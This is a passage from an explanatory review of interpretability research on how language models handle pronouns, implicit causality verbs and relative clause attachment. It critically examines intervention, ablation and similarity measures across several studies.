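Here h₁ is the state from the sentence under test and h₂ the state from the other sentence. R rotates both, D selects some of the rotated coordinates, and I − D selects the rest. The formula takes the coordinates selected by D from h₂ and the others from h₁, then rotates the result back.

The search adjusts R, with the model's weights fixed, until the swap produces the answer that the other sentence's relation implies. The researcher then tests the result on new sentences. Because the search selects R by its effect on the output, it can find a rotated copy of a noun that cosine similarity would miss.

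*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* applied this method to short texts about two people. In one text, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they", the second refers to a customer as "she", and the third mentions the technician again and leaves a gap for the pronoun. A model might choose "they" because that is the technician's pronoun, "she" because it is the most recent one, or "he" because of a stereotype about technicians.

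In six models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters, the search found a subspace for each of these three influences. At the best layer, swapping the subspace produced the predicted pronoun in 60% to 100% of tests, so all three influences can change the output. But swapping the subspace for the technician's own pronoun tended to succeed and fail on the same tests as swapping the one for the stereotype, so the two subspaces were not clearly distinct. An intervention can therefore show that some content affects the output without showing exactly what that content is, which is the problem at step 3.

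The study also reports that a combination of the three influences accounts for 91% to 99.5% of the behaviour of ten models. These percentages measure how similar two sets of probabilities are, not the share of pronouns predicted correctly. On this measure, a guess of one third for each pronoun would score 97.5% against a model that gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the three influences are the right explanation.

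The results for attention heads are more striking. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, switching off 11 heads that carry the technician's pronoun lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 29 such heads lowered accuracy from 88% to 30%. But in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the chosen heads mattered no more than random ones. These tests used only 50 texts each, but the largest effects are far too big to be due to chance.

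### Does high similarity guarantee similar function?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two representations that are similar in a strict sense are also functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. This result seems to make these interventions unnecessary.

In the proof, two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of the same input X are similar if they contain exactly the same information about X. Any task Y whose answer follows from X can then be solved equally well from either one. The reverse does not hold, because two representations can support the same task while differing in details irrelevant to it.

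They also prove a version for limited readers, such as those restricted to linear transformations. In experiments with 58 image models, they measured how well a simple transformation could reconstruct one layer's representation from another's. When the reconstruction was nearly perfect, the first representation could almost always replace the second with little loss of accuracy. The replacement also often worked well when the reconstruction was poor, as the theory allows.

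This is a good reason to take similarity seriously when comparing two models or two layers, but it does not apply to "mother" and "she" in GPT-2. Even if we treat their hidden states as two representations of the same sentence, they cannot contain the same information, because the vector for "mother" is the same whichever verb follows, whereas the vector for "she" can differ. The theorem's condition therefore fails for the information that the similarity contrast is about.

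The argument still fails if the score is high but imperfect. If the antecedent accounts for 0.5% of the variation in the pronoun's hidden state, a reconstruction could capture 99.5% of the variation and miss the antecedent entirely. Davis and van Schijndel's contrast of about 0.01, on a baseline of about 0.64, is much further from meeting the theorem's condition.

Almudévar and Ortega also use "functional" in a special sense. They ask whether a suitable reader could obtain the same answer from both representations, not whether the model's own later layers do so. Even if the theorem applied to two words, it would show that their hidden states encode the same distinctions, and steps 4 and 5 would remain open. The experiments did not include Transformers, and Almudévar and Ortega leave open whether the results carry over to language.

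### How interventions can mislead

Interventions can create hidden states that the model would never produce by itself. Grant and colleagues give a simple example in which the natural states fill a circle with radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre.

Such a state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers. But it may activate a part of the network that ordinary sentences leave inactive. The output could then change as predicted for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

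This concern applies to Hao and Linzen's largest effects, which they obtained with α = 5. That setting reverses each number coordinate and makes it four times its original size. Smaller values of α gave weaker effects but the same overall pattern, so the conclusion is more reliable than the exact percentages.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily a search can find the wrong route. They gave four language models artificial pathways that stayed inactive on all the test sentences but could respond when an intervention produced unusual activity. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" after fragments like "The king from Paris said that".

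Distributed alignment search often found the artificial pathways when run on the altered models. For pathways that caused unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Two common distance measures, used to check how unusual the inserted state was, did worse than chance at identifying these misleading successes on the pronoun task.

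The problem seems rarer in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of search on the agreement task, after the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine information. These figures may be too low because the check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

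Backup pathways cause the opposite error, making a component that the model uses appear unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests the smallest version of GPT-2 on completing a sentence with the right name. It reports that eight attention heads known to act as backups looked unimportant when the researchers removed one head at a time. Ranking heads this way separated the eight from the others with a score of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The score rose to 0.94 after the researchers removed the three main heads for the task.

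Compensation can be large. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve an answer from the text, and changes elsewhere in the network restored 0.97 units of the right answer's lead. On the same logarithmic scale, the model's whole preference for the expected pronoun in Duan and colleagues' test was 0.60. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but compensation this large could easily hide a preference of that size.

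Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair comes from components that already oppose the main ones in the intact model and have less to oppose once the main ones are removed. On either account, seeing little change after removing one head does not show that the model doesn't use that head.

### Testing the similarity contrast directly

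It is possible to intervene on exactly the part of the pronoun's hidden state that produces the similarity contrast. Let p be the hidden state of "she", and let n₁ and n₂ be those of "mother" and "girl", both scaled to length 1. Define d = n₁ − n₂. Then

cos(p, n₁) − cos(p, n₂) = p·d / |p|

If the nouns and the length of p are fixed, the gap between the two similarities depends only on the pronoun's component in the direction d. (For Pearson correlation, the researcher first subtracts each noun vector's mean from its coordinates.) The experiment would change this component by about as much as replacing "applauded" with "amused" normally does, and leave the rest of the pronoun's hidden state unchanged. Keeping the change to this size reduces the risk of activating an unusual pathway.

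The output has to be measured on later words, since the hidden state of "she" cannot affect the choice of "she". For example, the text could continue "was kind. The kind one was the", and the researcher could compare the probabilities of "mother" and "girl". These probabilities must first depend on whether the verb is "amused" or "applauded", because otherwise the verb has no effect to reproduce.

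If moving "she" towards "mother" in this way made "mother" a more likely answer, and equally large changes in random directions did not, the model would be using what the similarity measures. If only swapping the pronoun's whole hidden state worked, the model would be using something else in that state, perhaps a rotated copy of the noun or a marker for its position. If neither worked, the later words might still get the information directly from "amused" or "because". The researcher would then have to change those hidden states as well before concluding that the model does not use the distinction.

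## Why might a distinction appear inside a model but not in its predictions?

Changing "studied with" to "scolded" in "The woman studied with the chef of the aristocrats who" brought GPT-2 XL's hidden state for "who" slightly closer to its hidden state for "chef". The change had no detectable effect on the model's relative probabilities for "was" and "were". Davis and van Schijndel concluded that the model had learned a distinction but did not use it in its predictions, but other explanations also fit the results.

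The rival explanations matter only if the distinction is present inside the model and absent from its predictions, and either finding could be wrong. The rise in similarity could come from a common source, and the experiment on predictions could have missed an effect of up to about 0.7 bits.

### Ignoring the distinction, or never learning attachment

If the hidden state of "who" contains the information that the clause probably describes the chef, but GPT-2 XL doesn't use it to predict the verb, then changing that information should not change the probability of "was". Nobody seems to have tried this intervention for relative clauses, so the claim that the model doesn't use the information rests on the absence of an effect in 192 sentences. The model's pronoun predictions do depend on implicit causality, so it must use the distinction for some predictions.

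Davis and van Schijndel also considered that the models may never have learned to attach relative clauses. If so, the models should handle attachment badly even where implicit causality is not involved. Their earlier study, *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment* (2020), found this in recurrent networks. The networks favoured the lower noun even where grammar ruled it out, by an average of 1.15 in surprisal. This looks more like a preference for nearby nouns than knowledge of attachment. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* notes that the networks could learn either preference when trained on artificial data, so their design was not the obstacle.

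For Transformers, the researchers' evidence was that in the final layers, "was" and "were" stopped being more similar to the noun they agreed with. This evidence is weak because those layers come too late to affect the choice between "was" and "were".

### A stronger preference that hides a weaker one

A model might encode what the verb implies and how to attach a clause, but its predictions might still favor the nearest noun because that preference is stronger. Davis and van Schijndel tested this kind of explanation on pronouns in their follow-up, *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*.

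Spanish and Italian speakers usually leave out subject pronouns because the verb's ending helps identify the subject. Linguists call this pro drop. In the texts the researchers checked, only 2% of subjects in Spanish and 3% in Italian were pronouns, compared with 8% in Chinese, where pro drop is more restricted. English normally requires a subject. The researchers suspected that the models gave pronouns a low probability in general, and that this hid their preference for one pronoun over the other.

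The study tested nine BERT- and RoBERTa-type models, each trained on one language. The test sentences resembled "the man admired the woman because she was there", with the pronoun hidden, and used verbs from published studies of speakers of each language. In this example, English BERT gave "she" a probability of 0.97 and "he" 0.01.

The verb's bias clearly affected the English and Chinese models' pronoun predictions. English BERT gave the pronoun referring to the object an average probability of 0.72 after object-biased verbs and 0.52 after subject-biased ones. For Italian BERT, the averages were 0.21 and 0.19. Of the two Spanish models, BETO showed an effect only for pronouns referring to the object, and RuPERTa showed none.

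The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on Spanish and Italian sentences to which they had added the missing subject pronouns. They added 5,559 pronouns to 4,000 Spanish sentences and 4,608 to 3,798 Italian ones. They alternated the gender of the added pronouns and excluded the test verbs, so the models could not learn from the new data which noun those verbs favour. As a control, they trained copies of the models on the same sentences without the added pronouns, and these copies behaved much like the original models.

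After training with the added pronouns, all three Italian models showed the effect for both subject and object. In Italian BERT, the verb's effect grew from 0.02 to 0.07 on the object pronoun and from 0.02 to 0.06 on the subject pronoun.

The Spanish results were less clear. The researchers report that BETO gained an effect for the subject, but the averages in their appendix show the opposite pattern, with 0.16 after object-biased verbs and 0.13 after subject-biased ones. RuPERTa still showed no effect, even though the probability of its object pronouns had risen from about 0.1 to 0.48. Making pronouns more likely therefore does not automatically produce an effect of the verb.

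In the reverse test, the researchers removed subject pronouns from 4,000 English sentences and 935 Chinese ones. They report that training on these sentences severely weakened the effect in English. In Chinese BERT, the object pronoun became equally likely after both types of verb (0.23). They conclude that the Spanish and Italian models had learned both implicit causality and pro drop but ranked them wrongly, and that fine-tuning changed the ranking.

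The study's measure complicates this conclusion. The researchers compared absolute probabilities, so the effect can grow or shrink merely because all pronouns become more or less likely. A ratio avoids this problem. One can take the odds of the object pronoun against the subject pronoun after object-biased verbs, and divide them by the same odds after subject-biased verbs. A ratio of 1 means that the verb has no effect. For Italian BERT after training with added pronouns, it is

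(0.63 / 0.26) / (0.56 / 0.32) ≈ 1.4

The rounded averages in the appendix give these ratios for two of the models:

| Model and training | Object pronoun, after object-biased / subject-biased verbs | Subject pronoun, after object-biased / subject-biased verbs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian BERT, unchanged sentences | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 1.4 |
| Italian BERT, pronouns added | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 1.4 |
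| English RoBERTa, unchanged sentences | 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.31 / 0.37 | 1.5 |
| English RoBERTa, pronouns removed | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 1.8 |

By this measure, adding pronouns did not strengthen Italian BERT's preference, and removing them did not weaken English RoBERTa's. The study is good evidence that a preference can be hard to see when pronouns are rare, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning changed how much the verb matters. Pro drop also does not fully explain the difference between the languages, because the ratio for the original English BERT is 2.8, twice that for Italian BERT.

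A preference for the nearest noun would not hide the verb's effect in the same way. Let r be the strength of that preference in bits, and v the amount by which the main verb favours the higher noun. If the two simply add up, then for "the chef of the aristocrats who",

surprisal of "was" − surprisal of "were" = r − v

Changing the main verb changes this difference by the full change in v, however large r is. The change in probability, however, also depends on the starting difference. If v rises by 0.5 bits, the share of "was" rises from 21% to 28% when the starting difference is 1.89 bits, but only from 1.5% to 2.2% when it is 6 bits. A strong preference can therefore hide the effect in the model's choices or probabilities, but the effect should still appear in surprisal.

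This explanation can account for the 2020 surprisal result only if the preference for the nearest noun weakens the verb's influence as well as opposing it. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on sentences in which the clause clearly describes the higher noun, leaving out the test verbs, and then checking whether the effect of "scolded", measured in bits, grows.

### Measurements in different places

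The two measurements may also disagree because they come from different hidden states. This explanation is based on the design of the models and experiments, and no one seems to have tested it directly.

The surprisal of "was" comes from the last hidden state of "who", but the similarity between "was" and "chef" comes from the hidden states of "was". The final layers at "was" help predict the next word, which in the experiment's original sentence is "routinely" and could follow either verb form. Those layers may not need information about agreement, so the model could have had that information when predicting the verb even if it is missing there.

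Some evidence from newer models fits this account. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, compared the hidden states of pairs of closely matched sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The difference between the two sentences' hidden states sometimes rose sharply in the last layers. The researchers suggest that this happens because the model must switch to predicting a particular next word, which is likely to differ between the two sentences.

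This objection does not apply to the similarity between "who" and "chef", because the hidden state of "who" does produce the prediction. Both measurements also used the same sentences. They can still give different results, because the prediction depends on a different direction in that hidden state than the similarity does.

Let h be the last hidden state of "who" after normalisation, and let u₁ and u₂ be the vectors that the output layer uses to score "was" and "were". The logarithm of the odds of "was" against "were" is

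h·(u₁ − u₂)

Only the part of h along u₁ − u₂ affects the choice. Similarity to "chef" also depends on other features in the vector for "chef", such as profession. Suppose the first coordinate encodes grammatical number and the second encodes profession, so that "chef" is (1, 1) and u₁ − u₂ is (1, 0). If "scolded" changes h from (−1, 0.5) to (−1, 1), the dot product with "chef" rises from −0.5 to 0, but the odds of "was" stay the same.

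On this account, the model has not ignored anything that could have told it which verb form to use. One could check this by measuring how "scolded" changes the hidden state of "who" along u₁ − u₂ at every layer. If the hidden state shifted towards "was" in the middle layers and later layers cancelled the shift, that would suggest the model discards the information. If no layer showed a shift, the rise in similarity would more likely come from something other than number, although earlier layers might store number in a different direction.

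With pronouns, TransformerXL's predictions varied with the verb only for subjects, while its similarity scores varied with the verb only for objects. These results do not contradict each other, because the two measures used different sentences and different positions.

### A missing expectation of an explanation

Attachment may also require the model to infer that an explanation is coming, which the pronoun sentences make explicit. People seem to favour the higher noun after "detests" because they expect the relative clause to give an explanation. In "The mother amused the girl because", the word "because" already marks what follows as an explanation. A model could therefore encode whom an explanation is likely to be about, and use this for pronouns, without treating relative clauses as explanations.

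Evidence from German supports part of this account. In *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (2025), no model showed the human tendency to continue such sentences with an explanation. Only the largest German-only model (6.4 billion parameters) showed more human-like preferences about which person to mention.

A later paper, *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025), compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, and found that the tuned models tended more strongly to give explanations. If the main obstacle were that models don't expect explanations, instruction tuning should also strengthen the effect on attachment, but the evidence from English does not show this.

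### What newer models do with relative clauses

Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Investigating the use of pragmatic inferences*, repeated the prediction test with newer models. They used 60 pairs of fragments, such as "Melissa detests the children of the musician who" and "Melissa babysits the children of the musician who", and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" after each fragment. Forty of the pairs were new, so the models could not have seen them in training.

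All four Llama models shifted towards the higher noun after verbs like "detests". The paper gives the effects in natural logarithms, which convert to bits as follows:

| Model | Shift towards the higher noun, in bits |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.95 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.56 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 0.55 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.25 (not significant) |

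The Llama models still preferred the lower noun after both types of verb. People chose the higher noun in 36.5% of cases after neutral verbs and in 50.6% after implicit-causality verbs, a shift of about 0.8 bits. The tasks differ, but the verb's effect on the Llama models seems about as large as its effect on people. The models differ from people mainly in how strongly they favour the lower noun to begin with.

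This suggests that a strong preference for the nearest noun need not hide the verb's effect, because the two appear together here. It also shows that a model can learn the effect from next-word prediction alone, since two of the Llama models had no instruction tuning. Instruction tuning made little difference to the size of the effect.

The results also make the 2020 finding look less decisive. The experiment on GPT-2 XL could have missed an effect as large as the one in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models. If GPT-2 XL does lack the effect, the model's size is unlikely to be the reason, because it has about 1.5 billion parameters, more than the smallest Llama model's 1.2 billion. Differences in training data are a more likely cause.

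Pan and Kehler's statistical model allows for differences between items but not separately between verbs, so their result is less certain to hold for other verbs. They also did not examine hidden states, so their study does not show whether the hidden states of "who" in the Llama models become more similar to those of the higher noun.

Apart from implicit causality, models often handle attachment differently from people, and the differences vary by language. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* asked five models which noun a clause described. In English, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose the higher noun less than 1% of the time. In Spanish, where people in the comparison study preferred the lower noun, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the higher one 88% of the time. In Korean, where people prefer the higher noun, no model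 chose it more than 13% of the time. A preference for the nearest noun does not explain all of these results.

Studies disagree about whether models use meaning to attach clauses. *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet chose correctly when world knowledge settled the attachment, though perhaps by relying on stereotypes. *Missing the cues* tested eight models from the Claude 3, Claude 3.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o families and concluded that they were insensitive to cues such as which person's age was more plausible. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) varied the plausibility of events in Turkish sentences while keeping the grammar the same, and concluded that people use this information as expected but language models do not. Kamerath and De Santo's *Do LLMs Disambiguate Italian Relative Clause Attachment?*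 found that models differed from one another and generally failed to match people.

The ambiguity of an attachment can still show up both inside a model and in its predictions. Baroni and colleagues compared sentences such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold" with ones in which "boy" replaces "friend", so that only the mother could have given birth. In all six models, the ambiguous sentences had higher average surprisal. Their hidden states also tended to vary in slightly more independent directions.

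### What newer models do with implicit causality

Whether the pronoun preference appears depends on the model and on how researchers look for it. Kankowski and colleagues had Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model continue German sentences like "Lea fascinated Ted because". Before instruction tuning, only Mistral reliably distinguished verbs like "fascinate", which favour the subject, from verbs like "admire", which favour the object. After tuning, the two larger Llama models did too. The tuned Mistral model referred to the object 96.2% of the time after "admire"-type verbs, compared with 94.2% for people.

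The researchers suggest that the original models already contain the preference and that instruction tuning makes it appear in their output. This resembles the explanation for Spanish and Italian, but the evidence is weaker. The instruction-tuning data is far more varied than a few thousand sentences with added pronouns, and no one removed the test verbs from it, so the tuning may have taught the models the preference. The experiment also counted the continuations each model produced, and a weak preference in the original models' probabilities could be missing from those counts.

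The form of a question can have a similar effect. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the next sentence would begin with the subject. Its answers differed by 19.4 percentage points between subject-biased and object-biased verbs, compared with 47.2 points for people. Yes-or-no questions were the only form with which GPT-4o showed the effect in both of the study's tasks. A researcher who used only one of the other forms could have concluded that the model lacked the preference.

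Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the strongest models of 2026 may not fail in the same ways.

### A parallel case: "was building" and "built"

A comparable gap between similarity and behaviour appears in research on verb aspect, the way verbs present an event as ongoing or complete. If a boy was running, he ran. But a carpenter who was building a gazebo did not necessarily build one, because the work may have stopped halfway. Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' inferences reflect this difference.

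They tested seven models, each with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 400 pairs of statements, asking whether the second statement followed from the first. For sentences like the one about the gazebo, the right answer was "unknown". Six of the models wrongly answered "true" at least 94% of the time, and the seventh, a Qwen model, did so 53% of the time. Many answers stayed wrong even when the sentence added that a storm had destroyed the frame before the roof was on.

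Ma and Miyao measured the cosine similarity of pairs such as "was building" and "built" in BERT to find out whether the models failed to distinguish them. Across four classes of verb, the models made fewer errors on classes whose two forms were more similar (r = −0.93, p = 0.07). Verbs of motion such as "cross" had a median similarity of about 0.78 and the fewest errors, while verbs of creation such as "build" had a similarity of about 0.75 and more errors. If the errors came from confusing the two forms, classes with more similar forms should have had more errors. They conclude that models encode the difference, but that a strong bias toward predicting that people finish what they start overrides it.

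The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The similarity scores come from BERT and the errors from seven other models, so the study does not show that any one model encodes a distinction but fails to use it. The correlation is based on only four data points, one of which represents just eight verbs, and it is not significant at the usual threshold.

The similarity scores also measure the wrong distinction. "Was building" and "built" are different words, so even a model that doesn't represent completion could give them different vectors. The task requires inferring "ran" from "was running" but not "built a gazebo" from "was building a gazebo". A better test would check whether hidden states separate activities like running from tasks with an end point, like building a gazebo, and whether changing that information changes the model's answers.

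The study's prompting experiments provide better evidence of hidden knowledge. When the prompt explained the linguistic rule, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of wrongly inferring completion fell from 98% to 45%, and it still accepted 99% of the valid inferences about activities. The model could therefore apply the distinction when given the rule, but this does not show that it already knew the rule. When the prompt instead asked it to imagine three ways the event might be interrupted, the model stopped inferring completion but also rejected every valid inference about activities. That prompt made the model more cautious in general without helping it tell the two kinds of verb apart.
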